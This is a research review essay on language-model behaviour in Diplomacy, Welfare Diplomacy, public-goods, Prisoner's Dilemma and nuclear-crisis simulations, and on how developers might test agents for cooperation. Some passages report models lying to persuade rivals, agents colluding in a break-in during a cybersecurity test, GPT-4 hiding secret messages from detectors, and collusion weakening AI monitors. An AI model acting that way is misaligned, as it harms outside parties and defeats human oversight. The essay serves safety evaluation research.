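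In the two-agent games, o1's centres fell from 27 to 15 even though attacks made up 19% of its moves both times, so restraint doesn't explain the drop. Rivals can't have ganged up on o1 either, because it had only one opponent. They could have done so in the larger games, although the models rarely supported one another's attacks.

The games with messages may also have been shorter. In a separate test of their prompts, Yao and colleagues limited the total amount of text as well as the number of years. If they used the same limit here, negotiation would have used up the text allowance sooner and left less time to expand. But that should also have held back GPT-4o, which usually did better with messages.

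A researcher could test the two main explanations by having o1 read an irrelevant conversation, as long as the real one, before it moves. If o1 still played badly, the extra text would be enough to explain its decline. If it recovered, its promises or its rivals' messages would be more likely causes.

### Did good relations hold o3 back?

Duffy and colleagues found a similar pattern. o3 and Kimi-K2 scored highest, but the other powers regarded o3 much more favourably, even after allowing for the size of its military. The researchers suspected that good relations made o3 less likely to take its allies' territory, so they had both models play the same benchmark without messages.

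o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021) and by only 0.65 with them (p = 0.79). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were really equally good. The first result is therefore fairly good evidence that o3 was the better silent player, while the second is consistent with no difference.

That doesn't show that messages changed the gap. The change was 2.45 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, calculated from the reported figures. If messages made no difference, a change of at least 2.45 points would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

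Even if the gap did shrink, Kimi-K2 could have gained from negotiation without o3 losing anything. Kimi-K2 used threats effectively against weak neighbours, which it couldn't do in a silent game. o3 also wasn't always reluctant to attack a partner. It attacked Kimi-K2 after Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire.

Neither a friendly tone nor reliability clearly predicted success in the games with messages. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Mistral-Small sent the calmest messages, but Gemini scored 39.5 and Mistral-Small 31.1. Kimi-K2 broke far more promises than Gemini and scored about the same. General ability seems to have mattered more. Across the models tested, Diplomacy scores correlated at 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which chatbot gives the better answer.

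### Bold orders and persuasive messages

Aggressive instructions improved results for Devstral-Small. Playing France, it won 3 of 10 games with Duffy and colleagues' original prompts and 9 of 10 with their most aggressive ones. If the prompts made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. It also captured nearly twice as many centres with the most aggressive prompts.

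This is better evidence that bold moves help than that hostile talk does. The prompts were about orders and also made Devstral-Small name the centres it planned to capture, so they could have helped without changing its messages to other players. The usual opponents in the experiments were also small models that often wasted turns, so the same aggression might fail against players who can organise a defence.

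In the persuasion experiment, Turkey tried to win over hostile powers with different kinds of message. Lies and sincere apologies changed more opinions than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Among the models doing the persuading, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most successful, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no effect with any of these methods.

The experiment measured opinions rather than wins. It also favoured liars, because the talks lasted only one phase, which left no time to discover a lie and retaliate. In a full game, a lie that wins over another player in spring could turn that player hostile by autumn. A sincere apology carries less risk.

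### Cicero's victories

Meta's Cicero (2022) plays well without being persuasive. It combines a language model with a separate planning system, and chooses its intended moves before writing messages to fit them. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much Cicero's success depended on those messages.

The first experiment consisted of 180 games in which copies of Cicero played one another. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four played silently. In some games the three used ordinary language, in others they could send only messages about game actions, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games.

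Copies that sent messages about game actions did best, but they gained only 0.2 more centres than copies that sent random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres, so a copy's starting country mattered far more than whether its messages made sense. Only three players could talk, which limited the possible alliances, so messages might help more when all seven can negotiate.

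Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero playing the remaining powers. Cicero won 20 games, well above the 14 or so it would have won if every player had been equally good, given that it filled 99 of the 168 seats.

Before each round of talks, the researchers recorded what everyone planned to do. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient dropped their own plan and followed the suggestion. Cicero won most of the games, although it succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people, compared with 21.1% for people persuading one another.

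People didn't trust Cicero much, either, even though it was mostly honest. The researchers' detector found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero. About half of the detector's alarms were false, so these rates are rough. People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also admitted lying in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to one another. They knew in advance that a program was playing, which may have made them more suspicious and less worried about lying to it.

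Cicero's success is weak evidence about whether negotiation harms o1, because Cicero has a dedicated planner, while o1 has to negotiate and choose its orders with the same language model.

### What successful human players write

Human players who negotiate more tend to do better. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* covers 4,000 online games and compares how often players used each of eight negotiation tactics with how many supply centres they gained or lost in the same game year.

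| Tactic | Correlation with yearly gains | Link after accounting for message volume |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing game moves | 0.24 | Positive |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | Positive |
| Sharing information about others | 0.18 | Negative |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 | Negative |
| Apologising | 0.18 | No clear link |
| Paying compliments | 0.15 | No clear link |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | Negative |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | Negative |

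All eight correlations are positive, but they are small. Even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in yearly gains.

Message volume probably explains much of the pattern. A player who writes 60 sentences has more chances to apologise, give reasons and discuss moves than a player who writes five. The number of sentences correlated at 0.83 or higher with every tactic. Keen players may also write more and plan their moves more carefully, in which case their effort would explain both their messages and their gains.

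When the researchers controlled for the number of words and sentences, only discussing moves and building rapport were still positively linked to gains. Reassurance had the strongest negative link, but it may not cause losses, since players may offer more of it when an alliance is in trouble or just before they betray somebody. These adjusted results are also fragile, because all eight tactics rise and fall with the amount of talk, which makes their effects hard to separate.

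A similar problem is that success could cause negotiation as well as result from it. A player who is about to capture several centres has attacks to arrange and allies to coordinate, while a player with one trapped army has little to discuss.

The researchers compared eventual winners with losers when they held the same number of centres. With five centres, winners averaged 20 messages and losers 12.5, after adjusting for the year. With six, winners averaged 17.9 and losers 11.2. The difference was smaller with seven or eight centres, and with nine or more it was no longer statistically reliable.

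So the size of a player's position doesn't explain everything, but two players with five centres can have very different prospects. The eventual winner may have just risen from four, while the loser may have fallen from seven and be surrounded. A fairer comparison would use players who had the same number of centres and were gaining or losing them at the same rate.

The researchers also trained programs to predict whether a player would gain centres, using the tactics and length of the messages. The predictions were right about 61% of the time. The paper compares this with 50% for a simple guess, but its other figures imply that players gained centres in only about 46% of cases, so always guessing "no gain" would have been right about 54% of the time. Compared with that guess, the messages improve prediction only a little.

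### Traits that predicted winning

Talk seems to matter more in the five games that Shoresh and colleagues used, where players make deals, share resources or choose targets without a board to manage. The researchers rated eight models on their results, ranking GPT-5 first and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model last. The Mistral model did better than GPT-5 about a quarter of the time.

When the researchers removed communication, the gaps between models became much smaller. They take this as a sign that the games test social ability as well as analytical skill. But players who can't talk know much less about what others will do, so the gaps may have shrunk because the silent games depend more on luck.

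Shoresh and colleagues then compared pairs of players within each match to see which traits went with a higher score. Influencing others and being easy to predict were the best indicators. Assertiveness and learning from earlier rounds came next, while planning and accurately predicting others' actions were the weakest. Players who were easily influenced by rivals tended to score lower.

These traits predicted which player would score higher with an accuracy of 0.82 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when the researchers let each trait's importance vary between games. The accuracy was 0.75 when each trait had the same weight in every game, and 0.67 when they used only the models' overall ratings.

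The result for predictability is encouraging for honest players, since a player who announces a plan and follows it is easy to predict. But the measure doesn't distinguish such players from those who attack every round, who are also easy to predict. Influence ratings also partly reflect success. If Anna persuades Ben to spare her and attack Carla, a judge will rate Anna as influential, and she will probably score higher for the same reason. A stronger test would measure influence in one set of games and use it to predict the winners of another.

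Assertiveness helped in some of the five games and hurt in the rest, depending on what each game rewarded. In this study, assertiveness means choosing actions that leave other players worse off, such as taking a larger share of a common resource or using more ammunition on attacks.

The scoring rules in *Age of LLM* can make peace unattractive. A win is worth 3 points, a peaceful draw 1 and a loss 0, so two evenly matched players can each expect 1.5 points from fighting on and only 1 from making peace. The players, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, accepted only one of 14 peace offers and three of 46 ceasefire offers.

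The same holds when one player is stronger. Fighting gives the two players 3 points in total, unless they destroy each other and both get nothing. Peace gives them 2 in total. If *m* is the chance of mutual destruction, and no other result is possible, fighting yields an average total of 3(1 − *m*) points. Peace can be at least as good for both players only if that average is 2 or less, which requires *m* to be at least one third. If *m* is lower, at least one player does better on average by refusing peace, regardless of how the other player asks for it.

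## What do these tendencies imply for cooperative AI?

Cooperative AI is research on helping people and AI agents find and keep arrangements that benefit all of them. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed the field and listed four things that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions such as norms and laws. Perspective-taking looks like a sign of understanding, and a conditional plan looks like a step towards a commitment, but counting the messages that contain them doesn't show whether anyone ends up better off.

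Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but don't work together successfully. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach a deal that would have suited them. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, which usually harms someone else.

More peaceful talk might prevent some conflict, but it wouldn't fix miscoordination and could make collusion easier. Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two driving models. One had learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, which they describe as the rule in India. Either rule works if everybody follows it, but together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

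### Why a peaceful Diplomacy player may not be cooperative

Only one player can win Diplomacy outright, and every alliance excludes at least one player. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) argue in *Welfare Diplomacy* that the standard game is a poor test of cooperation because one player can do better only if another does worse.

Hammond and colleagues count an outcome as conflict only if someone could have done better without making anyone else worse off. No outcome in standard Diplomacy meets that test, so even a twenty-year war in the game would not count as conflict.

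Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules so that peace pays. In Welfare Diplomacy, each player earns points every winter:

welfare points = supply centres − military units

The game ends after a fixed number of years with no outright winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. A power with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, while one with five centres and two units earns three points. A power therefore gains points by disarming, as long as its neighbours don't invade.

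Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, early disarmament by everyone can be stable, meaning that no player gains by breaking it alone, because the others would rebuild their forces and seize the cheat's centres. Players score more the earlier they all disarm, but disarming early also gives a cheat time to rearm, so the arrangement needs a credible threat of punishment.

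The researchers score a group by multiplying the seven players' average yearly points and taking the seventh root. This measure penalises inequality. If all seven players average 3 points, the group scores 3. If six average 3.5 and the seventh gets nothing, the total is still 21 points, but the group scores 0.

The models tested, which date from 2023 or earlier, varied widely. GPT-4 did best, Claude Instant 1.2 did worst, and many did no better than a player that moved at random. The agents captured far fewer centres from one another than agents playing the standard game.

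The researchers then added an exploiter. It copied the GPT-4 agent until the other players had ten units or fewer between them, or until three years had passed. Then it switched to a program trained to play silent Diplomacy and invaded. Once it held more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it disarmed and collected its points. Even a single exploiter profited from this strategy. An annotator would probably have given the other agents an excellent peace score, but they kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had begun attacking. Mukobi and colleagues describe them as "extremely dovish and credulous".

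### Sharing and contributing

Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 test in which agents share a resource (a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution) and can ruin it by taking too much. The best of the 15 models preserved the resource in only 54% of runs.

A model that can work out how much to take from a shared resource won't necessarily limit itself to that amount. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models on managing a shared resource and, separately, on questions such as how much an agent could sustainably extract. GPT-4o and o3 answered accurately and kept the resource going for a long time. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini answered several kinds of question almost perfectly but exhausted the resource sooner.

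In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game without exchanging messages. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared pool. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the agents. A contributed token returned only 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it, so each agent did better by contributing nothing and taking its share of what the others gave.

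Agents could also choose a group with sanctions, where they could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. Agents received another 20 tokens a round for this stage, so each would earn 52 if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 or less | Chose the group with sanctions | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
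| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

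People in an earlier version of the game contributed 18.3 tokens and punished more often than they rewarded. Every model preferred rewards.

Groups that contributed generously didn't always earn much. At high effort, o3-mini agents contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each, but they earned only 37, less than if nobody had contributed. Punishment must explain the gap, because each punishment destroys four tokens (one from the punisher and three from the target), while rewards only transfer tokens between agents.

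### Does stronger reasoning reduce cooperation?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are often worse at cooperating. The bottom five rows of the table are all reasoning models, but they are also all from OpenAI. The top four come from three companies, so OpenAI's training could explain part of the difference. o3-mini's average contributions rose with reasoning effort. The researchers ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each.

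*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models choices in which the selfish option was also unethical. In one game, two AI companies decide whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. If only one does, it wins 75% of the new users. Across three such settings, the share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The moral setting raised every model's cooperation, and GPT-4o's rose from 20% to 68%.

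The three reasoning models ranked fifth, eighth and ninth. If reasoning made no difference, they would rank that low or lower about one time in twenty. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is selfish. Half of the opponents always defected, so an agent that cooperated with cooperators and retaliated against defectors would score only about 50%.

Comparing the same model with and without extended reasoning is more informative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it.

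The company that trained the model mattered more. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. These figures aren't fully comparable because the larger models played only against programmed strategies, once per setting, while the smaller ones also played one another. But uncooperative opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's score, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its opponent had just cooperated.

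Reasoning may instead make cooperation more conditional. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 gave more weight to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. Unlike the non-reasoning models, they also cooperated every time in a game where cooperating was always the better choice. Such a model would look less cooperative with a partner that cheats and more cooperative with a reliable one.

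Poor cooperation can also come from incompetence. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* gave agents tasks in which they lost nothing by helping one another. o3 used words such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever considered withholding help but still did badly because it made mistakes, which teaching it to be kinder wouldn't have fixed.

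### The same skills can help or harm

Dafoe and colleagues warn that many skills useful for cooperation are also useful for coercion. Perspective-taking, for example, can help an agent make a fair offer or set a trap. An agent that learns to make honest messages convincing can use the same skill to lie, and one that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat.

They are still optimistic about spreading these skills widely. If everybody gets better at cooperation, the gains add up, but if everybody gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve. That argument depends on the skills spreading fairly evenly. In Diplomacy, for example, Kimi-K2 bullied a weaker model, and nothing offset its advantage.

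In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) tested how well aggressive strategies perform. They asked GPT-4o to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma and then turn them into programs. In one condition, the model also criticised and rewrote each strategy before coding it. The table shows the average points per round for two of the three kinds of strategy.

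| Strategy | Against aggressive strategies | Against cooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, first draft | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative, first draft | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Aggressive, rewritten | 2.20 | 2.57 |
| Cooperative, rewritten | 2.53 | 2.99 |

With the first drafts, the best choice depends on how common aggression is. If a share *p* of opponents is aggressive and the rest are cooperative, an aggressive strategy earns 1.81*p* + 2.09(1 − *p*) and a cooperative one earns 1.55*p* + 3.00(1 − *p*). Aggression earns more only when *p* is above about 78%. A mostly cooperative population would therefore tend to stay cooperative, but a very aggressive one could remain aggressive.

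Whether aggression succeeds also depends on how players are scored. In the first drafts, aggressive strategies earned 2.09 against cooperative ones, which earned only 1.55. Aggression therefore works if a player only needs to beat its opponent, but a player that wants as many points as possible should cooperate and earn 3.00. Standard Diplomacy is closer to the first case and Welfare Diplomacy to the second, so training agents on standard Diplomacy could teach them to accept a loss in order to inflict a bigger one on their opponents.

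Rewriting made the aggressive strategies more successful, mainly by making them cooperate more. Willis and colleagues worry that this makes aggression more attractive. But rewriting also raised cooperative strategies' score against aggressive ones from 1.55 to 2.53, and cooperative strategies still scored higher than aggressive ones against both kinds of opponent.

### Cooperation against outsiders

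In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR described a case in which cooperation between agents was the problem. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Collusion doesn't require sophisticated agents. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. This suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

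Language-model agents that set prices for competing sellers could negotiate those prices with each other. One might write, "Let's stop this price war, since I know your costs are rising too," and both might keep the agreement. Such messages would get high scores for peace and perspective-taking while customers paid more. Whether the agents' cooperation is good therefore depends on how it affects people outside the conversation.

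Agents might also hide their agreements. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 passed secret messages inside ordinary text without detection 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. An annotator would label only the visible text. Both models are old, but the more capable one was better at concealment, which is a reason to test current models.

Collusion could weaken safety checks too, because many of them use one AI system to monitor or criticise another. An agent that tries to stay on good terms with every other agent could be a poor monitor.

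### Escalation in simulated crises

Crisis simulations are a reason to look beyond averages. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) had eight models advise real countries in 151 scenarios, answering every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of these recommended threats rather than strikes.

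Of the eight models, Gemini most often chose not to escalate (58% of responses), but it also most often recommended nuclear strikes (1.9%). A single peace score could make it look like the safest model despite those recommendations.

The models often changed their answers when asked again. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of them. Recommendations also depended on which country the models were advising. The average rate of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States, although some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

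Restraint in a crisis didn't carry over to arms control. Claude never recommended a nuclear strike, but it rejected arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other models did. Some of the apparent refusals may have been conditional plans, because the answer format offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

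Conditional threats are riskier. Jensen and colleagues note that in Payne's nuclear crisis games, a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side back down.

Rare hostile acts can matter more than a model's usual behaviour, because a model that sends mostly peaceful messages could still start a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an earlier simulation by Rivera and colleagues, in which language models ran rival countries. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally produced violent or nuclear outbursts.

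### What should developers train for?

Developers could train agents to be peaceful towards everybody. This makes most sense where mistakes are irreversible, because an agent that mistakes a military exercise for an attack won't start a war if it is reluctant to fight. But others can exploit such an agent, as in Welfare Diplomacy, which harms its user. It may also be generous when this helps no one. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites research in which agents contributed just as much to a public good even when the good returned nothing.

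A reciprocal agent, such as one that plays tit-for-tat, protects the user better because it gives even selfish partners a reason to cooperate. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent defected.

Agents that retaliate risk starting a feud by accident. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and one defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other. Each gets 5 points in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

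Some forgiveness prevents this without rewarding cheats. Suppose an agent always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and forgives a defection with probability *q*. An opponent that always defects gets 5 points when the agent forgives it and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4*q* per round. One that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages (5 + 3*q*)/2. Steady cooperation earns 3, so in a long game the agent can forgive up to one defection in three without either strategy earning more than cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 forgave far fewer, but some of its opponents were programs that always defected.

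Reciprocity also depends on the chance to retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 of Affonso's ten-round games and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Retaliation can also hurt bystanders, as in Backmann and colleagues' privacy game, where a company that retaliates by committing a violation of its own harms users who did nothing wrong.

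Another option is to make agents loyal to their users and rely on rules to protect everybody else, as a lawyer represents one client but mustn't lie to the court. People would know whose side an agent was on, and few would want one that gave their money away. Clear rules can also work. In one case, an instruction not to be the first to break a contract sharply reduced breaches between customers and caterers.

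But rules don't prevent every harmful behavior. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. It might break no rule, but if everybody had such an assistant, nobody could find a table. Hammond and colleagues also point out that perfectly loyal agents can still come into conflict when their users' interests clash.

Developers can combine loyalty, reciprocity and peacefulness in one agent. Loyalty determines whose interests the agent serves, and reciprocity determines how it treats partners who might cheat. Peacefulness should count for more when mistakes are harder to undo. An agent that retaliates too quickly over a late delivery may lose its user a supplier, but retaliating too quickly in a nuclear crisis could kill millions of people.

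### Message scores in testing before release

Scoring messages takes little effort, so testers could use the scores to choose which of thousands of conversations to read. A sudden rise in hostile proposals, or in friendly agreements between agents that should be competing, would be worth investigating. Testers could also use the conditional-plan label to collect an agent's offers and threats, then check whether the agent carries them out.

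The scores could help testers compare successive versions of a model in the same game. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A developer that tested only the old version could be badly wrong about the new one. Nobody knows whether models' messages change as much between versions as their moves do.

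A good peace score shouldn't be enough for a model to pass a release test, because agents trained to raise that score might learn to propose attacks without naming the victim. The test would also need to record what the agents did and how everybody fared, including people outside the agreement. It should include at least one partner that tries to exploit the agents.

The choice of partners matters because, as Hammond and colleagues complain, developers usually test AI systems in isolation. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can fully explain a group's behaviour by studying its members or their environment separately. The two driving models, each reasonable alone, are a simple example.

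Tests with short histories can also mislead. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), in Prisoner's Dilemma runs without explicit reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in both cases. A test that showed only one past round would have found almost no difference between the three models.

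Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every prompt, shuffling the answer options and varying the country that the model advises. Detecting rare disasters requires far more repetition than their five runs. If an agent starts a catastrophic war in one game out of 1,000, a test of 20 games has a 98% chance of missing it. Testers would need about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing one such war. They could identify the war from the record of moves, and the messages might help explain how it began.
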